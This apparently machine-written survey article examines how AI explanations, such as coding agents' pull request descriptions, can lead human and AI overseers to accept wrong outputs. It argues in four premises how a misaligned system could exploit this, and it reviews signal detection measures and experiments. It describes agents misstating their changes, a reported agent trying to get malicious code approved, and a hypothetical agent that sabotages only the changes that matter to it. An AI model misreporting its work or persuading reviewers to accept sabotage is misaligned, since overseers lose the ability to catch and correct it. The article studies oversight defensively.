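# AI explanations as a means of persuading overseers to accept wrong outputs

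## AI explanations in oversight and the argument that they can be misused

AI systems often provide an explanation with their work, such as a computer program or a medical recommendation. The explanation is text or a display that serves as a reason to accept the work. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether to accept it. Explanations can help overseers find mistakes, but they can also lead overseers to accept work that is wrong. Some AI safety researchers worry that a system with its own aims could use explanations for this purpose.

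In a familiar case from software development, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision) is asked to speed up a website's login service. It changes 1,400 lines across thirty files and submits them as a pull request, the standard way for programmers to propose changes for review. The agent's own description appears at the top. It lists what the agent changed and which tests it ran, and argues that nothing in the change weakens security. An engineer has to approve or reject the request. Reading every line and tracing its effects on the rest of the program would take most of a day, and six more pull requests are waiting, so the engineer reads the description, looks at the few places it mentions, and decides.

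According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026), coding agents communicate with human reviewers mainly through pull request descriptions, which are not always true. Gong and colleagues scored how well the description matched the code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents, using rough signs such as whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned. Only 1.7% were scored as badly mismatched, though the rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% across agents. They also sorted 432 partial or full mismatches by hand, and the most common fault, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent had never made. Projects accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others, so reviewers may well catch many of these mismatches. But reviewers can see the same rough signs that the score used, so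 a description that names the right files but misstates what their code does could get past both the reviewers and the score.

The volume of work makes close reading even rarer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published. AI agents write more than 90% of the code that the AI company Anthropic adds to its codebase. AI monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The technology news site The Decoder reported that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers under such a load must choose between rubber-stamping the work and passing the review to more AI agents.

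### Why overseers ask for explanations

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify limited attention and limited expertise as two of the bottlenecks in human supervision. An explanation may ease both, since it can direct the engineer to the forty lines that matter and supply a fact about the login service that the engineer did not know. An AI overseer, which the literature often calls an AI judge, can attend to far more than a human can, but it may still be unable to test what it reads. In that case, it depends on the explanation much as the engineer does.

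Overseers' verdicts also shape the systems they oversee. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In the usual procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training then pushes the first model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. This procedure rewards correctness only to the extent that raters can recognise it, and when they can't, the score tracks what looks right to them.

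*CAMEL* (2026), a paper on reward models, notes that developers have since broadened the sources of feedback to include AI judges as well as people. This makes feedback cheaper, but such methods still "simply shift the optimization target to the human (or AI) evaluator," according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

A misaligned system is one that pursues something other than what its overseers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment more broadly, as any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A coding agent that pursues approval of its changes, whether or not they are sound, is misaligned under both definitions, even if it has no larger plan. Developers have no method that reliably rules out misalignment, which is one reason to have overseers.

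### What a system can hand over

The agent could give the engineer four different kinds of support for its pull request. The distinctions between them draw on *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

The agent might tell the engineer that the change is ready and ask for approval without explaining why. Unless the engineer redoes the work, they can then only trust the agent blindly or disregard it.

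The agent could instead supply evidence that the engineer can inspect, such as tests to rerun or the lines that handle passwords. Whether inspecting the evidence is enough to verify an answer depends on the question. Fok and Weld show this with two examples in which a system highlights text to support its answer. When the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm verifies the answer. But a system that judges a film review to be favourable can highlight the warm opening lines and still be wrong, because the review turns negative later.

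An argument helps an overseer more when its steps can be checked. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, anyone can follow a line drawn from entrance to exit and see that it crosses no wall. Fok and Weld compare this with certificates in computer science. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once. If the line through the maze crosses a wall, that argument fails, but the maze may still have a way out. The argument also has to fit the claim. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them is little help. Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest path to each, which lets the overseer compare them, though the overseer still has to trust that each path is the shortest.

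An explanation can also include a claim that the overseer must take on trust. For example, the agent writes that it examined every other part of the program that uses the login service and found none that depends on the old behaviour. If true, this is an excellent reason to approve. But to check it, the engineer would have to find and read all those parts, which is the work the description was supposed to save. Such a claim looks more like support than the bare answer does, but the engineer's only reason to believe either is the agent's reliability.

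Most real explanations mix claims that the overseer can check with claims that the overseer can't. A thirty-line description may contain two tests that the engineer can rerun and twenty-eight lines of assertion. Which claims can be checked also depends on the overseer. The engineer who wrote the login service might confirm the claim about its other uses from memory, and an AI overseer with access to the whole program might confirm it in seconds. Fok and Weld therefore treat verification as a spectrum that depends on the person, the task and the form of the explanation.

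### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, which is a separate question from whether it can be checked. The contrast between faithful and persuasive explanations goes back to early work on interpretable machine learning, the field that tries to make the workings of AI models understandable. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished "descriptive" explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or expectations.

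Persuasion in this sense need not be dishonest. Cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can read it makes it more persuasive in Herman's terms. But researchers often test explanations by whether people understand and trust them, and people understand and trust what fits their expectations. Past a certain point, when those expectations are mistaken, explanations score better by agreeing with the mistake. Methods that score well then get published and copied, which spreads the bias through the field without anyone intending it. One of Herman's two proposals was to build the most accurate explanation possible first and then adapt it to the reader, so that accuracy and appeal are controlled separately.

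Later work mostly uses the term "plausibility" where Herman spoke of persuasion. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need one. People's ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility. Language models can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the explanations these models give of their own answers are plausible by default because of how developers train them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise warns that current systems can give fluent, persuasive explanations that miss what influenced the output.

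Faithfulness, meaning accuracy about how a system reached its answer, is not always what an overseer needs from an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights show nothing about how the system works, but its users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem and later find a proof, which establishes the theorem even though it does not show how the guess arose. Conversely, the thousands of numerical weights inside a large statistical model are a perfectly faithful account of its answer but are useless to a person checking it. Fok and Weld are therefore right to put verification first when the overseer is judging a single answer. Faithfulness matters when the overseer wants to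 predict what the system will do next, and most of all when the question is whether the system is pursuing a goal it has not disclosed.

### The argument in four premises

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) treats the explanation as a separate channel between an AI system and the person who makes the decision. An attacker can change the decision by altering only the explanation, leaving the task and the system's answer as they are. The attacker in the paper is an outsider who tampers with the system, whereas the concern about misaligned systems is that the system itself could be the attacker.

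1. The overseer's verdict depends on the system's explanation, because checking the work directly costs too much.
2. Explanations raise acceptance of wrong outputs as well as right ones.
3. For many wrong outputs, a capable system can find an explanation about as convincing as a true one.
4. Training, or the system's own aims, lead it to give that explanation.

Therefore the system gains influence over verdicts that does not depend on being right.

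Premise 1 is weakest where overseers can check results directly. The engineer can time the new login service without reading an explanation of its speed. The premise is strongest for what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. The paper's main example is the judgement that a new AI model is safe to deploy, which no overseer can check directly without deploying the model. In most fields later work exposes an early error, but an error in this judgement could cause harm before anyone discovers it.

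In some experiments, people followed wrong AI advice more often when it came with an explanation, which supports premise 2. The premise does not require explanations to increase acceptance of right and wrong outputs equally. An explanation that persuades many more overseers when the output is right than when it is wrong may be well worth having, but it still gives the system some influence when the output is wrong.

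Premise 3 depends on whether true explanations have an advantage over false ones. They do in the maze, where a false path must visibly cross a wall somewhere. Any false account must likewise conflict with the facts at some point, but even a careful overseer may miss the conflict if it lies in a part of the work that they do not have the resources to check. For example, the agent's sentence about other uses of the login service reads the same whether it is true or false. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 1, and gets weaker as checking takes fewer resources. It also claims less than it may seem to, because a system that can choose which wrong output to put forward needs a good defence only for the outputs it chooses.

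Premise 4 covers two routes, one through training and one in which the system misleads on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues describe the first, which needs no hidden aim. When reviewers' approval shapes a model, the errors they notice lose reward and the ones they miss do not, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback processes, so this effect may grow with capability. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes a case of the second route. During a July 2026 security test with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off, an agent tried to get a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The institute cautions that it cannot yet say how likely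 such behaviour is elsewhere.

The two routes can produce the same number of wrong acceptances but very different harm. Errors left over from training occur wherever the raters happened to be weak, while a system with aims of its own can behave well on a thousand pull requests and use its influence on the one that matters to those aims.

The conclusion is about the influence a system has over its overseer, which the system may not use. A well-aligned system might have a great deal of influence and do no damage. But then the safety comes from the system, and the overseer, whose job is to guard against misalignment, contributes little.

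### Which premise each remedy attacks

Making direct checking easier weakens premise 1. Automatic tests, audits of a random sample, and splitting a large task into parts small enough to verify all let the overseer rely less on the explanation. A second AI model can also help if it examines the code itself, but a model that reads only the agent's description depends on the explanation just as the original overseer did. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting can make every part verifiable, since some parts will require judgement on which experts disagree.

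Premise 2 is about how overseers respond, so the remedies aimed at it change the overseer or the conditions of review. An organisation can select and train its reviewers, have them form a view before they see the explanation, or design the review screen so that the agent must point out its most important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues list several such measures but expect them to be insufficient, because no review screen can remove the limits of human judgement.

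Countermeasures to premise 3 are meant to make a convincing explanation harder to find for a wrong output than for a right one. A second AI of similar ability can look for the flaw in the explanation and argue against it. The overseer can also disregard claims that rest on trust and count only evidence and steps that someone can check, but will then reject some right outputs that lack such support.

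Changes to training target premise 4. Developers can reward explanations for holding up when checked, or for leading overseers to correct verdicts, instead of for winning approval, as they do now. This requires tasks where developers know the right answer, and they have to hope that the system behaves the same way on tasks where they don't. Even if it does, the change removes only the incentive that training created. A system that already had aims of its own could choose to be honest only while overseers could check its explanations, so blocking the second route requires methods that detect or prevent such aims.

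## Measuring whether an explanation informs or only persuades

If an engineer approves more pull requests after reading their descriptions, the descriptions may have improved the engineer's discrimination, which is how well an overseer tells right outputs from wrong ones. They may instead have lowered the engineer's acceptance threshold, which is how much support an overseer requires before accepting any output. An explanation can also do both. The difference matters because better discrimination means the overseer accepts fewer wrong outputs at a given threshold, while a lower threshold means the overseer accepts more outputs, both right and wrong.

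Psychologists separate informing from persuading with signal detection theory, which applies whenever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of juries. A judge's definition of reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using the theory to assess people who oversee AI.

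### How the two quantities are calculated

The theory assumes that each output leaves the overseer with an impression of how well supported it is. Right outputs seem better supported on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong outputs seem better supported than some right ones. The overseer accepts every output whose impression is above a cut-off. In the simplest version, the impressions of right and wrong outputs follow separate normal (bell-shaped) curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The acceptance threshold (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. If c is negative, the overseer accepts some outputs that look more like typical wrong ones than typical right ones.

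Nobody can observe these impressions, but two rejection rates are enough to work out d′ and c. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, so the wrong acceptance rate is 1 − CRR. The incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then CRR = Φ(c + d′/2) and IRR = Φ(c − d′/2). The function z reverses Φ: z(p) is the point on the curve with a share p below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both rates gives

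d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

An overseer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however strict they are.

How well this method separates d′ from the threshold depends on its assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if one curve is wider than the other, d′ will change with the threshold even when the overlap between the curves stays the same, and that this can't be detected from "accept" or "reject" verdicts alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well the theory fits language models by asking them whether texts were AI-written and telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. This information should affect only the threshold. After excluding comparisons where the models gave nearly the same answer every time, the threshold moved reliably in all 14 that remained, and d′ in only three. Over the whole experiment, d′ still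 changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so small changes in d′ deserve little weight.

### An example in which accuracy rises and oversight gets worse

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs, of which 70 are right, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
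| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 30 (40%) | 16.5 of 30 (55%) |
| Accuracy | 74% | 76.5% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.70 |

Without explanations, CRR is 0.60 and IRR is 0.20. Since z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.20) = −0.842, d′ is 1.10 and c is −0.29. With explanations, CRR is 0.45 and IRR is 0.10, so z(0.45) = −0.126 and z(0.10) = −1.282.

Accuracy rises by 2.5 points, mostly because the overseer has become less strict. If d′ had stayed at 1.10 while c fell to −0.70, accuracy would have reached 75.8%, which accounts for 1.8 of the 2.5 points. When most outputs are right, accepting more of everything tends to raise accuracy. The overseer accepts seven more right outputs and 4.5 more wrong ones, so the change helps overall only if accepting a wrong output does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

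Now suppose the outputs come from a misaligned system that errs rarely, but where it matters. Of 1,000 pull requests, 990 are sound and ten contain deliberate sabotage. If the acceptance rates are the same as before, explanations raise accuracy from 79.8% to 89.6%, but they also raise the expected number of sabotaged changes the overseer accepts from 4 to 5.5. Explanations now do more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than 66 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. A backdoor into every customer's account could easily do more harm than delaying 66 pull requests.

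The relative gap widens if the system needs several successes. Suppose the company withdraws the system as soon as a reviewer catches one sabotaged change. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of getting three such changes through rises from 6% to 17%. These figures may be too low, because the 55% is an average over ordinary errors, not errors a system has picked.

Lowering the threshold for accepting AI advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond AI advice* using a model based on signal detection theory. They compared the model with ten datasets, in fields from skin cancer diagnosis to detecting faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and in about 20% of those where it was wrong. In one task, spotting fake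 hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by following the AI more often. This reasoning assumes that a system's errors are accidents, so that its past accuracy is a fair guide to the next case.

### Fourteen AI judges of answers about images

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured both quantities in 14 AI models that judged answers to questions about images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that AI models tend to misdescribe. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 of them and right for 84.

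The image, question and answer stayed the same while the explanation varied. The judges saw no explanation, a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning produced with the answer, or a text written to persuade with one of 41 techniques. The two controls were an empty explanation, which referred to careful examination in general terms but contained nothing about the question, and a mismatched explanation, which was reasoning taken from a different question in the same field.

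| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

Explanations that supported the answer made judges more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Average d′ rose by less than 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, though a modest effect in either direction is possible. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, a drop too small to reflect most of the damage. For one judge, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose even though its rejection of wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

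In the controls, empty text made judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation cannot account for the shift in their threshold. The text had to support the particular answer to have that effect. Deliberate persuasion had no more effect than plain justification. Three AI raters scored how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and their scores were unrelated to how much rejection of wrong answers fell. A misaligned system might therefore need no special skill in persuasion, and a filter for manipulative language would probably miss much of the problem.

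The shift also occurred when judges had been sure an answer was wrong. With a supportive explanation, they accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, compared with 10% with the empty text. In a separate test with 12 judges, a plain justification cut rejection of wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%, and adding a red box around the object named in the answer cut it further, to 50.3%. The box was in the right place even when the answer was wrong, so a judge could confirm that the object was there and still accept a wrong answer about it.

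These judges were weak overseers. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, and they averaged only 52.1% when they answered the questions themselves. Cai and colleagues also ran the models with adjustable reasoning at the lowest setting. A second set of 70 easier questions partly addresses this limitation. The judges answered 93.2% of those correctly on their own, yet persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. The effect was about half as large as on the harder questions, which fits the idea that explanations have more influence when answers are hard to check.

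Two judges did not become more accepting on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and slightly more with them. Its threshold rose about as much with empty text, which contained no information about the answer, as with real explanations, so their content seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising by 0.22 to 0.50 depending on the kind of explanation. But d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, and explanations misled Luna on the separate set of images.

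Cai and colleagues then tested five one-sentence instructions on ten of the judges, using persuasive explanations. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised rejection by 13%. Warning it that the explanation might bias or persuade it had less effect, as did telling it to summarise the explanation before judging. Results differed greatly between models. The instruction to be conservative raised rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so developers would have to test any such instruction on the judge they plan to use.

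### Explanations that make overseers stricter

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. Five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation either met all the criteria or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the overseer had a customer review that exposed the fault. The recommendation came alone or with an account of how the assistant had checked it. In the most elaborate account, the assistant claimed to have verified the criterion that a faulty recommendation broke.

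The overseers caught more than 99% of the faulty recommendations, whichever explanation they read, but they wrongly rejected 39% of the sound ones when there was no explanation and 60% when there was a detailed one. Their strictness, measured by c, rose from 0.94 to about 1.6. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of ability, but d′, which measures how well they told sound recommendations from faulty ones, rose slightly from 2.4 to 2.7. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated this reason, but three of the five overseers still rejected more sound recommendations as the explanations grew more detailed. The rejection rates of the other two, both Claude models from Anthropic, hardly changed.

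The results may differ from those of the image study because the restaurant evidence was easier to use. The restaurant overseers had the decisive fact as text and were told to verify claims, so a longer account mainly gave them more claims to confirm. The image judges had to find the decisive fact in a picture. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an account could hide an error that the overseer cannot readily see. The two studies also used different models and instructions, so comparing them cannot establish the cause of the difference.

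The evidence on people is mixed too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The threshold for saying that the theme was present was 0.19 lower for people who saw an AI recommendation than for people who had no AI help, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. Neither accuracy nor discrimination (d′) differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different. The threshold was for saying that the theme was present, whatever the AI had recommended, so it is only indirect evidence about accepting AI advice. Berger and colleagues measured acceptance of advice directly and found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination (d′) or threshold (c) across 16 experimental conditions with explanations.

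### What other measures miss

Many studies of explanations measure how much people say they trust the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and that one can occur without the other. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of proposed shift plans, and several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but their acceptance rate did not change significantly. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan itself, which neither a trust questionnaire nor the acceptance rate would have revealed. Fan and colleagues' trust gap, which compares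 trust in right outputs with trust in wrong ones, is more informative than a single average, but it still measures an attitude.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction, a behavioural measure, as the share of all decisions that match the system's. In the worked example it rises from 68% to 79.5%, but that increase alone does not show how much came from accepting wrong outputs. The agreement fraction also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer without help. The switch fraction excludes those cases by measuring how often people change to the system's answer after initially disagreeing with it. For answers on a continuous scale, researchers use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's. Neither the switch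 fraction nor the weight of advice distinguishes shifts towards wrong answers from shifts towards right ones.

Two further measures in *Knowing About Knowing* do separate them. The first is the share of people's initially wrong answers that they switched when the system was right. The second is the share of their initially right answers that they kept when the system was wrong. Together, these are enough to calculate d′ and c for cases of disagreement. But both measures require the person to answer before seeing the advice, and an engineer reviewing a pull request usually reads the description before forming a view of the code.

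Final accuracy takes account of which outputs were right, but it depends heavily on how many were. If 99% of outputs are right, an overseer who accepts everything scores 99%. Some researchers instead report a flip rate, the share of an overseer's correct rejections that become acceptances once an explanation is added. Cai and colleagues object that this rate depends on how many wrong answers the overseer rejected before seeing the explanation. An overseer who rejects 80 wrong answers and flips on 40 has the same rate as one who rejects four and flips on two, although the first accepts twenty times as many additional errors. They recommend reporting verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, together with d′ and c.

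Even d′ and c can be calculated only for outputs already known to be right or wrong, and the hardest kinds of oversight may have few of these. Researchers can plant errors, as Chen and colleagues did, but the results then describe how overseers respond to those kinds of error, and a misaligned system might select different ones.

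## Experiments in which explanations made people accept wrong AI advice

Many early experiments concluded that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. In one study, people predicting strangers' income brackets were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also points out that an experiment cannot reveal uncritical trust if the AI almost never errs.

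Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people online. Participants decided whether 50 reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, written by one of the researchers. Participants earned money for each right answer, and on the reviews they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

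Explanations did not raise overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlights. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, which offset the gain.

The book reviews were an exception. For these, explaining the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they came to rely on the AI less after seeing it fail on obvious cases. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who did the logic questions.

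### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models usually explain an answer in a paragraph, even when no one asks for one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system answered each question first, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants saw each answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The researchers told it which answer to justify but did not ask it to persuade or mislead. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the internet, and they were not told whether their answers were right.

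Applying the formulas for d′ and c to the pooled acceptance rates gives the last two columns below.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

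Without sources, d′ is below zero because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the high rates of accepting wrong answers are a poor guide to everyday use. The differences between the rows are more informative. An explanation alone mainly lowered the acceptance threshold. Sources alone raised d′ by about 0.5 and barely changed the threshold. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised the rate of accepting wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

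The benefit of sources is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Part of that gap may come from differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't, since Kim and colleagues did not assign people to open the links.

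People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though they still usually accepted it. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. One, for example, stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was a reliable sign that the answer was wrong.

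Later experiments with written explanations have found weaker effects on people's acceptance of wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within the range of chance. The results are compatible with a modest rise or a small fall in overreliance, so they neither confirm nor contradict Kim and colleagues on that point. The paper cautions against taking the gain on correct advice as a sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

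*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by more or less persuasive explanations. The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy, however persuasive they were. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive ones made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this finding needs replication.

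### Screening proposals for a competition

Overseers in a workplace often have many cases to judge and no quick way to verify any of them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the proposals were entries to a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve, and 72 of the evaluators were experts. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, with or without written reasons.

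A later version of the paper reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes that version's finding that written reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject. As a result, they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", decisions to go against the AI when it was wrong. The 2025 abstract claimed only that written reasons "may increase" the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential.

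The reasons do not seem to have changed the overall rate of agreement with the AI much. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the technology company Okoone, reports agreement of roughly 75% with or without reasons, compared with 54% among evaluators who never saw the recommendations. If those figures are right, the reasons mostly changed which recommendations people followed.

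Two features of the study limit what it implies for other kinds of oversight. First, the benchmark was the judgement of four experts, so a "wrong" rejection is one they disagreed with, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. Second, the effect was strongest for advice to reject. Okoone attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad news more heavily than good, and to rejection requiring no commitment. A coding agent that submits a pull request argues for approval, so neither factor would help it persuade a reviewer.

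### Medical diagnosis

In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure in case vignettes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that advice from a biased AI, accompanied by explanations, lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. The explanations therefore failed as a safeguard, but the 9.1-point drop combines their effect with that of the bad advice, so it does not establish that clinicians would have done better without the explanations.

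Comparing explained advice with unexplained advice isolates the effect of the explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes one such experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction. They were not significantly more accurate with the map than with the prediction alone. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, so the medical evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of publications.

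*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) reports one of the larger experiments, in which 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. The AI's answer came with a confidence score only, with a heat map of the regions that had influenced it, with similar images, or with a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy.

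| Help | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

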